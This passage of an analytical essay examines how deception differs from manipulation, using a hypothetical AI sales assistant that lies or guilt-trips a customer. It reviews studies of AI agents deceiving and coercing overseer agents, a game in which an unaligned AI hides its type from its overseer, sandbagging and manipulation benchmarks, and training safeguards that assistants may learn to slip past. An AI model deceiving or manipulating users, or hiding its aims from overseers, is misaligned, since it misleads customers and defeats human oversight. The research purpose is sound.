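Suppose the customer knows that devices like this fail at a rate of either 10% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely. Before hearing anything, they expect a rate of 20%. At that rate, they would expect to lose 80 without the plan, so they wouldn't pay 100 for it.

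Let $t$ be the customer's trust, meaning how likely they think it is that the assistant reports the true rate, whatever it is. They assume that an assistant that doesn't do this says 30% regardless. If the true rate is 30%, they are certain to hear "30%". If it is 10%, they hear "30%" with probability $1-t$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives the probability that the rate really is 30%:

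$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-t)} = \frac{1}{2-t}.$$

| Trust in the assistant | Probability that the rate is 30% | Believed rate | Cost of refusing | Buys at 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 80 | No |
| 50% | 67% | 23.3% | 93 | No |
| 67% | 75% | 25% | 100 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 83% | 26.7% | 107 | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 120 | Yes |

The believed rate passes 25% when trust passes two-thirds. A more sceptical customer, who at first thought the higher rate 20% likely, would buy only if their trust was above about 92%.

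Trust of 80% can be reasonable. Suppose that assistants like this one quote failure rates for 1,000 products, half with each rate, and misreport a fifth of the lower rates as 30%. Customers hear "30%" about 600 products, and it is true of 500. The average failure rate for those 600 is 26.7%, so customers who buy the plan save about 7 each on average. A customer with 80% trust is therefore calibrated (their degrees of belief match the actual frequencies), and buying is the right decision on the evidence. This customer happens to be looking at one of the other 100 products and loses 60.

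The assistant has deceived the customer by the result test, because the customer acts as though more than a quarter of the devices fail and would refuse the plan if they learned otherwise. The assistant still passes the route test, because a customer who thought about it for another hour would reach the same number.

At 50% trust, the lie still raises the customer's degree of belief from 20% to 23.3%, further from the truth. But they refuse the plan, just as they would if they knew the true rate, so if belief is defined as acceptance, they have a true belief. *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* gives the more natural verdict, because it counts a less accurate degree of belief as a way of being misled.

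### Does a false belief impair reasoning?

Many philosophers would deny that (a) leaves the customer's reasoning intact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of it. A false belief falls short, so on this account anyone who lies in order to be believed is manipulating. Akbulut and colleagues, who also treat deception as a kind of manipulation, borrow Noggle's phrase "faulty mental state" for what manipulation induces.

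Massimo Renzo's more recent account explains why this seems plausible. He holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, and does so by using the person's rational faculties rather than bypassing them. Message (a) fits this description well. The customer has a good reason to refuse the plan, because only 10% of the devices fail, but the lie ensures that careful thought leads them to buy it.

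Whether the customer failed to respond to their reasons depends on what counts as a reason. The customer missed an important one if reasons are facts about the world, but responded as well as anyone could if reasons are whatever the available evidence supports.

Treating reasons as facts has the awkward consequence that manipulating someone's beliefs becomes the same thing as trying to deceive them. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate and who sincerely but wrongly calls a ball in. A player who accepts the call has a false belief, but it would be odd to say that the umpire had impaired the player's reasoning, since the player would have reasoned the same way if the umpire had been cheating. Noggle and Renzo can exclude the honest umpire because they require intention. But then the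 two cases differ only in what the umpire intends, and asking how the player came to believe the call adds nothing to asking whether the belief is false.

Krstić and Saville (2019) argue for the same conclusion differently in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*. They hold that someone can deceive under uncertainty without adding a false premise to the victim's reasoning, and that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it. The customer with 80% trust seems to illustrate both points. This customer never concludes that the rate is definitely 30%, and reasons from the true premises that the assistant said 30% and that such assistants are usually truthful. Krstić and Saville conclude that deception is covert manipulation.

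Their view covers (a), but it drops the idea that manipulation is bad for reasoning. An honest adviser also relies on the other person's reasoning, so their view can separate manipulation from persuasion only by its covertness. Cohen also gives an example of covert manipulation that doesn't seem deceptive. Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers her neighbour Isaac, who used to be proud of his carpentry but has felt worthless since a stroke. She asks him about the shelf and he eagerly agrees to make it, believing that she came for his help, though her real purpose was to help him. Cohen denies that she deceived him, since she did need a shelf and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives. A critic could say that she deceived him about her motive, but would then have to call much ordinary tact deceptive.

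### The storyteller and the passer-by

In a footnote to his 2018 paper, Cohen favoured treating deception as a subset of manipulation, but by 2023 he had changed his mind. One of his arguments is that some philosophers think people can deceive unintentionally, whereas manipulation has to be intentional. That won't persuade anyone who thinks deception has to be intentional too, so Cohen adds two examples that don't depend on unintentional deception being possible.

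In the first case, Larry compulsively makes up believable stories when asked questions. He knows his listeners expect the truth, but he cares only about the beauty of the stories, not their effect. Cohen argues that Larry deceives people, because he knowingly tells them falsehoods where they are entitled to expect the truth. But Larry doesn't manipulate them, because manipulation requires an intention to influence someone. A sceptic might say that anyone who tells a story must have some faint intention to affect the listener. Cohen replies that almost everything people do refers indirectly to others in this way, so such a weak intention can't be enough.

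The premise about manipulation is plausible, but the claim that Larry deceives anyone is doubtful. His pleasure comes from telling the story, so his payoff doesn't depend on how his listeners react. On the causal definition, he therefore can't intend their reactions, and he hasn't deceived them. He hasn't even lied in the traditional sense, because he doesn't speak in order to be believed. On the incentive-based definition, Larry would have an incentive to deceive, as the AI in SmartVault does, if honest answers would have led his listeners to act differently. So the example separates deception from manipulation only if deception doesn't require an intention to mislead.

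In Cohen's other example, a man in a bad mood is waiting at a traffic light when a stranger asks whether the street leads to the market. The man lies that he has no clue, because a truthful reply might invite another question. This is clearly deception by the formal definition. The man wants the stranger to leave, and he wouldn't mind telling the truth if the stranger were certain to leave anyway. The stranger acts as though the man doesn't know the way, which is false, and would presumably ask again on finding out that he does.

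Cohen argues that this lie isn't manipulation by describing what manipulation is typically like. People talk of pulling strings and pushing buttons because a manipulator plays with the target, paying attention to how the target's mind works and giving them a part in a scheme. The man at the traffic light, by contrast, wants nothing to do with the stranger. Cohen compares a crude lie like his to turning someone's head away so that they can't see, which is closer to coercion than to manipulation. He acknowledges that this isn't a proof, because nobody has a complete theory of manipulation to check it against.

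If manipulation requires a plan for steering the target, (a) may be manipulative after all. The assistant needs a figure above 25% to make the sale, but the customer probably wouldn't believe 90%. It has to think about what this customer will believe, and it wants the customer to play a part in its plan. That looks manipulative by Cohen's description of what manipulation is like, but not by his distinction between supplying wrong data and disturbing judgement.

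The distinction between wrong information and disturbed judgement separates deception from manipulation better than planning does. Manipulators often plan, but a good teacher also studies how students think and plans how to change their minds. And a web tool that automatically keeps whichever page design sells most can wear customers down without any insight into them. The distinction is also enough to classify the example of the man at the traffic light, who gave the stranger wrong information but left the stranger's judgement alone. The same is true of the assistant in (a).

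Cohen also suggests that lying is a bad model for manipulation, because a false statement misleads by itself, while someone who misleads through implicature has to steer the hearer's interpretation. This would make the true but misleading inspection figure in (b) more manipulative than the lie in (a). But the suggestion fits (a) poorly, because liars also have to anticipate their hearers to be believed, as the choice of 30% shows. The route test treats the two messages alike, since neither customer would have decided differently in a neutral state.

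### Calibrated and still deceived

The lie moved the customer with 80% trust further from the truth, but in the war game and the shutdown game, the signal doesn't change the target's degree of belief at all. The target knows that a strong S and a weak S both defend, or that aligned and unaligned AIs both help, so it learns nothing from either action. The table shows which cases count as deception under the intention-based definition.

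| Target | False proposition | Probability before the signal | Probability after it | Probability after an honest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with 80% trust | The failure rate is 30% | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| T, facing a weak S | S is strong | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Human, facing an unaligned AI | The AI is aligned | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three targets are calibrated, and each makes a decision at least as good as any other given the evidence. Under the definition, each still holds a false belief, because believing something means acting as one would after observing it to be true.

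The definition gives a strange result in the shutdown game. At the equilibrium, leaving the AI running earns the human 0 on average, and shutting it down would also earn 0. Under the definition, a human who leaves it running believes that it is aligned. If the human had broken the tie the other way, they would count as believing that it was unaligned, even though in both cases they would think there was a 50% chance that it was aligned.

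Changing the stakes has a similar effect. Suppose T earned 10 instead of 1 for attacking a weak S, and S still always defended. Attacking would earn T 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average and holding back would earn 0.9, so T would attack. T would count as believing S was weak despite being 90% sure S was strong.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance, but argue that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This makes sense for the signaller, because S cares whether T attacks, not what odds T assigns. It also makes some sense for safety, because an overseer who leaves an unaligned AI running faces the same danger whether they were 50% or 99% sure it was aligned.

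Still, "false belief" is the wrong description of T's state of mind. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of sun hasn't said anything false if it rains, at least if it rains on a tenth of such days. S's defence doesn't fool T, who would give the same odds without it. S has withheld information that an honest policy would have revealed, which, as with the unread report, may only amount to keeping someone ignorant. Cohen quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deception where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. By that standard, an AI that hides its type from its overseer may well be a deceiver, while an army that hides its weakness from an enemy probably isn't, although the two games have almost the same structure. The causal models leave out the obligations that would distinguish the two cases.

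A graded measure of deception would avoid the question of when a degree of belief becomes false. Ward and colleagues concede that such a measure might be more precise than their yes-or-no version. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) propose one based on regret, which uses beliefs, actions and utility to quantify deception. In its simplest form, regret is what someone loses by not deciding on the basis of the truth. The customer's regret is 60, T's is 1 and the human overseer's is 2, each in the units of its own game. These numbers don't depend on whether anyone's belief was false. They don't show by themselves whether the signaller did anything wrong, since someone who loses a fair bet also has regret in this sense.

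### A lie that fails and a lie too bold to doubt

Suppose the customer looks up the manufacturer's figures after reading (a), finds that 10% of the devices fail, and refuses the plan. The assistant has still lied, but the customer doesn't hold the false belief that the formal definition requires. Under the route test, there is no manipulation either, because the customer would also have refused in a neutral state.

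Noggle's account gives a different answer because it defines manipulative action as an attempt. On that account, the assistant manipulated the customer even though it did not deceive them, since "deceive" is a success verb and the attempt failed. This is a strange example of manipulation without deception, because deceiving the customer was all the assistant tried to do.

A lie can also succeed because it is hard to believe. In an example from Cohen, the hearer accepts an unbelievable claim, thinking the speaker surely wouldn't risk such a lie, and the speaker counts on this reaction.

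In the shop, the assistant might say that 90% of the devices fail. Suppose the customer had given this a 1% chance and otherwise expected a rate of 10%. But a shop that told such a blatant lie could face an enormous fine, and the customer thinks that only one assistant in a thousand would take that risk. The probability that the claim is true is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

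The believed rate is about 83%, and the customer buys. If the customer thought one assistant in ten would take the risk, the probability would be 9%, the believed rate would be 17%, and the customer would refuse.

Cohen classifies this as manipulation and not deception, because the hearer went wrong by misjudging the speaker's boldness.

The arithmetic counts against this, because the formula is the same as for (a), with a less likely claim and a more trusted speaker. In (a) the customer also relies on an estimate of how likely the assistant is to lie, and also goes wrong by relying on it. If that turns deception into manipulation, then (a) isn't deception either, nor is any other lie that the hearer weighs carefully. Cohen could reply that most people accept what others tell them without estimating anything. That is true of trusting hearers, but it would be odd if an assistant could deceive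 only customers who didn't stop to think.

If only one assistant in a thousand would dare to tell such a lie, the customer's estimate was right and they were unlucky. Their judgement worked properly on misleading evidence. The bold lie is therefore deception under the formal definition, if the assistant was trying to make the sale, but it isn't manipulation under the route test. Cohen reaches the opposite verdict. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply to Cohen, also objects that his definition excludes clear cases of deception, and defends one based on evidence instead. Under such a definition, the boldness of the claim could itself be the misleading evidence.

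### Persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents

Experiments on AI agents have compared lies with other kinds of influence. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested how well AI agents can influence each other. They distinguish three processes by what each one does to the target's decision-making:

- Persuasion provides information, arguments or framings that the target takes into account, so that the target comes to prefer the requested action.
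- Deception feeds false information into the target's factual premises.
- Coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs.

Under this scheme, the lie in (a) is deception because of what goes into the customer's reasoning, which is close to Cohen's idea of wrong data. The scheme lists manipulation as one technique within persuasion, not as its own category. Persuasion also includes social pressure, so the guilt trip in (c) would probably fall under the same heading as the plain truth in (d).

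In the three main environments, one agent asked an overseer agent to approve something the overseer had good grounds to reject: a proposal that had to comply with European data protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a report that had to follow a research plan registered in advance. The first agent was told to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer in some runs, but not in baseline runs. In a fourth environment, two agents negotiated a meeting time. In a fifth, which tested only persuasion, one AI researcher tried to redirect another's work. The first four environments produced over 52,000 usable transcripts.

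| Instruction | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Rise when the agent attempted it and followed the rules | Meetings at the preferred time | Negotiations with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The approval figures combine the three oversight environments. Part of each rise may come from persistence, because an agent told to influence the overseer could keep trying after a rejection, while baseline runs ended at the first decision. But this applied to all three kinds of influence, so it doesn't obviously explain why deception did best.

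The agents mixed the three processes. The instructions for persuasion forbade making things up, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts in the oversight environments contained a false claim, as did 42% of the coercion transcripts. The baseline rate was 3.5%. Smith and colleagues therefore interpret the results as the effects of giving each instruction, not of each kind of influence by itself. For persuasion, the distinction may not matter much, since the effect was similar when they excluded the transcripts with false claims.

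Their test for false claims also shows how hard it is to detect deception from the text. A statement counted as false only if the scenario's documents contradicted it. In the code reviews, most approvals without a false claim depended partly on things the requesting agent could not have known, such as which traffic a particular server would let through, and the overseer repeated these as facts. The scorer would also have missed the true but misleading figure in (b). When asked afterwards whether they had said anything they believed was false, the agents acknowledged their false claims at rates from 18% for one model to 100% for another. An agent that denies it may be lying again, or it may have believed its claim, in which case the claim was not a lie.

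The overseers treated threats and false claims differently. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time and said the threat had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time. In the deception runs, 43% of transcripts with false claims ended in approval, compared with 27% of those without. A good reasoner would do roughly the same, because a colleague's statement about code is usually evidence of whether it is safe, and a threat is not. Agents rarely made false claims at baseline, so a fairly trusting overseer would usually have been right. Whether that trust was reasonable in a given run depends on what the overseer could have checked.

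## Influence that leaves no false belief

In message (c), the shop assistant gives the true failure rate of 10% and then makes the customer feel guilty about refusing the repair plan. The customer expects to pay 40 for repairs without the plan and would pay another 70 to avoid the guilt, so they buy the plan for 100.

The customer knows the failure rate is below a quarter and buys anyway, so they don't count as believing it is higher, and the assistant hasn't deceived them about it. The message isn't deception under the incentive-based definition either, because the guilt works on someone who can already see the rate. The message fails only the route test, because the customer would refuse in a neutral state.

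### Is guilt a cost like any other?

A critic could object that this customer is reasoning well. Guilt is unpleasant, and people reasonably pay to avoid unpleasant things. If refusing would really feel as bad as losing 110, then buying at 100 is the right choice.

Suppose the shop instead charged a fee of 70 to anyone who turned the plan down. The customer would face the same total of 110 and would buy. They would buy even in a neutral mood, because they would still owe the fee if they refused, so the fee isn't manipulative on the route test. It may be unfair or even coercive, but it doesn't interfere with the customer's reasoning. The test treats (c) differently only because the model makes the emotional burden of refusing depend on the customer's state. Anyone who builds the model this way is assuming that guilt isn't a reason to buy a repair plan in the way that a fee is.

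It is a weak defence of this assumption to say that the guilt will be gone by the next morning while the 100 won't come back, because a dental patient sensibly pays for an anaesthetic to avoid pain that would also have passed by evening. A better defence is Noggle's idea that an emotion can fail to fit the situation. Guilt, unlike toothache, is a response to having wronged someone, and the customer hasn't wronged the assistant. The verdict then depends on the guilt being misplaced, and we can't establish that from the model alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if they were about to do something seriously immoral.

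Treating manipulation as pressure avoids the problem by accepting that the burden is real. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best option but takes it to stay on good terms. Faden and her co-authors call this manipulation and place it between persuasion and coercion. On their account, (c) is manipulative because the assistant made refusing harder, whether or not guilt distorted anyone's thinking. The drawback is that the fee would probably count as manipulation too.

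### Manipulation in plain view

Cohen collects several cases in which the target understands exactly what the other person is doing. In one, a mother's guilt trip works on her daughter even though the daughter sees through it. The route test handles this case well, because the daughter would have done as she liked without the guilt.

In another case, from Anne Barnhill, one parent wants to go camping and the other doesn't. They have agreed to make such decisions between themselves. While they are discussing it, the first parent calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and the children cheer. The second parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them.

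Most people would call this manipulative, but neither test identifies it. The second parent has no false belief, and their judgement is working properly. A neutral mood would change nothing, because the children would still be disappointed. The same would be true if the shop assistant got the customer's child excited about the repair plan, and the child's disappointment mattered as much to the customer as a loss of 70. The critic is right that the loss is real in these cases. The manipulator has changed the target's situation, not their reasoning. On Joseph Raz's distinction, that is closer to coercion, although it would be odd to say that cheering children coerced anyone.

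Open flattery is easier to classify. Dan, who is feeling lazy, tells John that a maths problem is a bit too difficult for him and that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for flattery but takes on the problem anyway. Dan's remark about the difficulty seems untrue, so the case isn't entirely free of falsehood. But if John sees through that too, he is acting only out of pride, and without its influence he would tell Dan to solve the problem himself.

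Cohen also cites open-label placebos, which are pills that doctors tell patients are placebos. He reports growing evidence that they work anyway. This is a weaker example of manipulation because patients make an informed decision to take the pills and would make the same decision in a neutral state. Whatever bypasses their reasoning affects their symptoms, not their decision.

| Case | Relevant false belief | Choice in a neutral state | Route test |
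|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's guilt trip | None | Daughter does as she likes | Manipulation |
| Camping trip | None | Parent still goes | Not manipulation |
| Flattery that John sees through | None | John declines | Manipulation |
| Open-label placebo | None | Patient still takes the pills | Not manipulation |

### Does every manipulator hide an intention?

Radim Bělohrad argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. If he is right, these cases do involve false beliefs, but about the manipulator and not about repair plans or camping. Cohen reconstructs the argument in two steps:

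1. All manipulators conceal their true intentions.
2. Concealing one's intentions gives the other person a false belief about one's state of mind, and is therefore deception.

The mother, the flatterer and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone are all counterexamples to the first premise. Bělohrad accepts that targets sometimes see through a manipulator, but he thinks the important question is whether the manipulator could be completely explicit about their intentions and still succeed.

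Cohen doesn't see why that should be the important question. If a mother merely announced that she could make her daughter feel guilty, the announcement wouldn't work, because she wouldn't have done the thing that causes the guilt. It doesn't follow that a real guilt trip has to be concealed. The shop assistant could add to (c) that it was mentioning its efforts in order to make refusing uncomfortable. The customer might then feel less guilty, but the assistant would still make the sale unless the felt cost fell from 70 to 60 or below.

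Bělohrad's other defence is to reclassify open manipulation as coercion. If someone sees what is happening and still can't resist, perhaps they had no real choice. Cohen tests this on open seduction and finds several absurd consequences:

- People usually aren't to blame for what they do under coercion, so anyone who committed adultery after an open seduction would have an excuse.
- A wife seduces her husband to keep him at home, and he starts pretending that he needs to go out so that she will keep doing it. Each sees through the other and carries on willingly, but they would count as coercing each other.
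- Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives, whose attention makes doctors more likely to prescribe the company's products. The doctors know why the representatives are there, but nobody would say that a pleasant conversation had coerced them.

He adds that knowing about an influence normally gives people more control over how they respond. If open guilt trips were coercive, hidden ones would be even more so, and Bělohrad would have trouble explaining why those are still manipulation.

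The argument needs both premises, so these replies are enough to defeat it. Cohen also rejects the second premise. He applies Carson's condition on withheld information to intentions, and argues that people aren't generally entitled to know each other's intentions. A duty to reveal them would harm people's privacy and dignity by exposing their inner lives to anyone they talked to.

Cohen's example is Nicole, who asks Isaac to build her a shelf so that he will feel useful again. She manipulates him by playing on his pride in his carpentry and his fondness for her, but Cohen denies that hiding her motive deceives him. If people had to disclose such motives, it would be much harder to help anyone without hurting their self-respect.

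The intention-based definition may give a different result. Suppose Isaac would have been too hurt to build the shelf if he had known Nicole's motive. He then acts on a false belief that she doesn't share, and she intends him to build the shelf so that he regains his confidence. All the conditions for deception hold, because the causal model leaves out what neighbours owe each other.

Cohen's appeal to privacy depends on the speaker being a person. It isn't clear that an AI sales assistant run by a shop has an inner life whose privacy needs protecting, and a customer could reasonably expect to hear about its commission. An AI that hides its purpose may therefore be deceiving its users, even if Nicole doesn't deceive Isaac.

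### Which propositions belong in the model

Whether (c) is deceptive therefore depends partly on which of the customer's beliefs we consider. So far the model includes the failure rate but not what the customer thinks of the assistant. Suppose we add the proposition "the assistant is on my side", which is false because the assistant only wants its commission.

The customer may feel guilty because they think the assistant has been doing them a favour. If learning the truth would reduce the felt cost from 70 to 20, refusing would cost 60 and they would refuse, so they count as believing that the assistant is on their side. The assistant would send (c) whether or not it was on their side, so it doesn't count as believing that it is. It also intends the sale. This makes (c) deception under the intention-based definition, although the message and the sale are the same as before.

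But learning the truth doesn't always remove guilt. If it would reduce the felt cost only to 65, the customer would buy anyway, like the daughter who knows what her mother is doing. Their decision wouldn't depend on whether the assistant was on their side, so they wouldn't count as believing that it was. We can therefore test Bělohrad's claim case by case, by asking whether the target would have acted differently on discovering the hidden intention. The intention makes the influence deceptive, in this formal sense, only if they would have.

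A bigger problem arises with the proposition that the customer's own device will fail, which is a variable in the original model. The customer would buy if they learned that the device would fail, and refuse if they learned that it wouldn't, since the only penalty for refusing would then be the 70 in guilt. The acceptance test therefore implies that the customer believes the device will fail, even though they know that the chance is only 10%.

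| Proposition | If the customer learned it was true | If the customer learned it was false | Counts as a belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of devices fail | Buys | Buys | No |
| The assistant is on my side (guilt would fall to 20) | Buys | Refuses | Yes |
| The assistant is on my side (guilt would fall to 65) | Buys | Buys | No |
| This device will fail | Buys | Refuses | Yes |

If the device then works, as nine in ten do, (c) counts as deception about whether it would fail. That can't be right, because a customer who bought a fairly priced plan for 30 after reading the plain truth in (d) would also count as believing that their device would fail. Oddly, making the customer feel guiltier would remove the false belief. If refusing felt like a loss of 110, they would buy even if they knew the device would never fail, so they would no longer count as believing that it would.

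A modeller could exclude this proposition by including only claims that the customer would agree with if asked. The customer might agree that "this assistant is on my side", but would not agree that "my device will fail". This restores the ordinary verdict on (c), but we could then no longer work out beliefs from behaviour alone, which was one of the main attractions of defining belief as acceptance.

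### Paul, Mary and the accidental false belief

Emotional influence can also produce false beliefs by accident. In an example from Cohen's 2018 paper, Paul tries to make Mary like him and unintentionally gives her some false beliefs. Cohen concludes that Paul has manipulated Mary without deceiving her, because deception requires intending to cause the false belief.

The formal definition requires Paul to intend Mary's decision, but not her belief. Suppose he wants her to have dinner with him, and his attentiveness makes her think he is single. He isn't, but it hasn't occurred to him that she might be wondering. She accepts, but would have declined if she had known. Paul intends her to accept, and she acts on a false belief that he doesn't share. The definition therefore counts Paul as deceiving Mary, even though he never thought about that belief.

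If Mary would have come to dinner even if she had known Paul wasn't single, she wouldn't count as believing he was single, so there would be no deception. This makes deception depend on whether the mistake affected her decision, when it should depend on what Paul was trying to do.

We could correct this by adding a variable for Mary's belief and requiring Paul to intend that belief as well. Paul's own picture of the situation doesn't include this belief, so he can't intend it, and the revised definition matches Cohen's view.

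The correction is harder to apply to a trained AI, because training can favour a behaviour for its effects even if nothing in the system represents them. Suppose an assistant's charm increases sales only because it leads customers to mistake the assistant for an impartial adviser. If we retrained the assistant with customers who would make this mistake anyway, it might drop the charm. If it did, the assistant intended the mistake according to the behavioural version of intention, although it may have been as unaware of the mistake as Paul was.

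### Changing what people want

Some influence changes people's behaviour without convincing them of anything. Robert Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway.

Recommender systems can affect people in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues discuss a causal diagram by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which a system repeatedly chooses posts for a user. Each choice changes the user's state, and that state affects how much reward the system can get from later choices. The system therefore has an incentive to control what the user likes.

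A system can't make anyone addicted with one recommendation, but it might with hundreds over time. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that many platforms seemed to be considering a switch to methods that optimize long-term measures. These methods were originally meant partly to reduce clickbait, but they also give a system more opportunity to change its users gradually, which would be harder to detect. Even a system that only predicts the next click might come to do this if its owners kept retraining and adjusting it to increase profits.

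Suppose someone who used to watch cookery videos now spends every evening watching political arguments. She knows what she is watching and how long she spends on it, and she wants to watch more. There may be no fact she could learn that would make her stop, so the definitions of deception may not apply to her case.

The result of the route test depends on whether her tastes are part of her "state". If they are, restoring her old tastes would change what she watches, so the system manipulated her. By the same reasoning, a system that gradually introduced her to jazz would have manipulated her. If tastes aren't part of her state, neither change counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues criticize a definition that treats any significant change in preferences as manipulation, because people's preferences change anyway and often for the better.

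The same thing could happen in the shop. Over several months, the assistant might send the customer true stories about expensive breakdowns, until the thought of a surprise bill bothers them so much that going without cover feels like a loss of 65. Refusing would then count as a loss of 105, so they would buy. Unlike the guilt in (c), this feeling lasts, and a year later the customer may still be glad they bought the plan. Many people knowingly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so the preference isn't irrational.

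Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users about their preferences for the future. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, or ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The first question seems more useful, because a system that can change what people want may also change what they approve of. The customer would probably have said in advance that they didn't want to become more anxious about repairs. But platforms have a financial interest in ignoring such answers, and it may be wrong to act on some of them.

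### Testing people and simulated users

Two 2026 studies measured manipulative tactics in conversations, including some that don't require saying anything false. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments in the UK, the US and India on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and about two-thirds of them then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting them to support a policy. The researchers also told it to use manipulative cues with half of these participants, and not to deceive the other half or invent misinformation. The remaining third of participants read one-sided information cards instead.

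A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of cue, such as appeals to guilt. The last three columns below are calculated from the study's participant counts.

| Public policy experiments | Responses with a cue | Strengthened their view | Switched sides | Signed a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 56% | 49% | 40% |
| Given only the goal | 8.8% | 55% | 46% | 39% |
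| Information cards | – | 47% | 31% | 34% |

The rate of cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but outcomes didn't differ to a statistically significant degree between the two groups that talked to it. Results were different on the other subjects. On investments, 49% of participants strengthened their view when the model was told to manipulate, 42% when it had only the goal and 17% with the cards. On health, the figures were 59%, 50% and 58%, so the model that had only the goal did worse than the cards.

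Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour in the direction the model was pushing, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news were more likely to do so. The model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The analysis was also exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

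The experiments weren't designed to detect influence like (c), in which someone acts against an unchanged belief. The petition always matched the view the participant had just expressed, and the investment and health tasks asked people to put money behind the option they had chosen. Someone who still opposed a policy but felt too guilty to refuse the model's request had no opportunity to show it.

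The cue counts are approximate too. The model that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human raters only 57% of the time on a set weighted towards borderline cases. Identifying manipulative cues takes some interpretation, and experts and laypeople didn't agree well on them either.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in June, tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, such as a consumer choice or a request for emotional support. The models talked with simulated users instead of people, and each conversation lasted four turns. A judge model scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 and the user's resistance from 0 to 1.

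By the studies' own definitions, the tactics differ in what kind of falsehood they need, if any. The table shows the clearer cases.

| Study | Needs a false or exaggerated claim | Needs a false impression of the AI's aims or attitude | Can work without any falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | False promises, appeals to fear | – | Appeals to guilt, pressure to conform |
| Yue and colleagues | Fabrication, faked authority, denial of facts | Tactical deception, strategic sandbagging, flattery to gain trust | Emotional blackmail, encouraging dependency |

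The three strategies listed for Yue and colleagues in the middle column were the most common, each averaging above 3 points. They fit Bělohrad's claim that manipulators misrepresent their intentions, but this is partly because the study gave every assistant a hidden goal and instructed it never to mention that goal.

Emotional blackmail was much rarer, averaging below 1 point, but it had the strongest negative correlation with resistance (−0.81). Dependency came next (−0.73), ahead of fabrication (−0.57). However, each additional point of fabrication went with a larger fall in resistance (0.11) than each additional point of emotional blackmail (0.06).

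These correlations should be treated with caution. The assistants received a description of the user's weaknesses, and the simulated users were told to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant targeted them, which could make emotional pressure look more effective than it is. The same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance, and was told not to give a tactic a zero lightly. The results from real people deserve more weight on whether guilt works, although they measure changes of opinion, not reluctant purchases.

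When Yue and colleagues added instructions in the benchmark to prioritize results such as steering the user towards an option or keeping them talking, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for fabrication fell by 0.47 points, while its scores for emotional blackmail and dependency rose by 0.36 and 0.70. The model made up less and relied more on tactics that can work without a false statement. When GPT-5.4 received the same kind of instructions, its simulated users resisted almost as well as before.

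## What a safeguard built on one definition lets through

A developer who trains the shop assistant with a check for false beliefs will stop different messages than one who checks for bypassed reasoning. If sales still earn a commission, training will tend to push the assistant towards whatever the check misses.

### Removing the reward for influence

Path-specific objectives, the training method behind the route test, remove an agent's reward for changing a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. As in that test, Farquhar and colleagues recalculate the rewards with that part set to what it would be after a default action. They then train the agent on those rewards.

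In a small demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, and the short path would give 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If we treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its current value, pushing them doesn't make the short path more rewarding, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. An AI shop assistant trained this way would have no reason to make customers feel guilty, though it might still take advantage of customers who already felt guilty.

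The method removes a motive for influencing people, but not always the influence itself. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if unmotivated influence is mostly harmless, which is hard to prove.

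Sahbane and colleagues used a blunter version to prevent deception. They deleted the arrow from S's decision to T's decision during training, so that nothing S did could affect T. In the war game, S can then earn only the 1 point for doing what suits its type, so it learns the honest policy.

### Checking each policy for deception

Shielding leaves the incentive alone and inspects the policies that result. S starts with a reference policy that the developer knows to be safe. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

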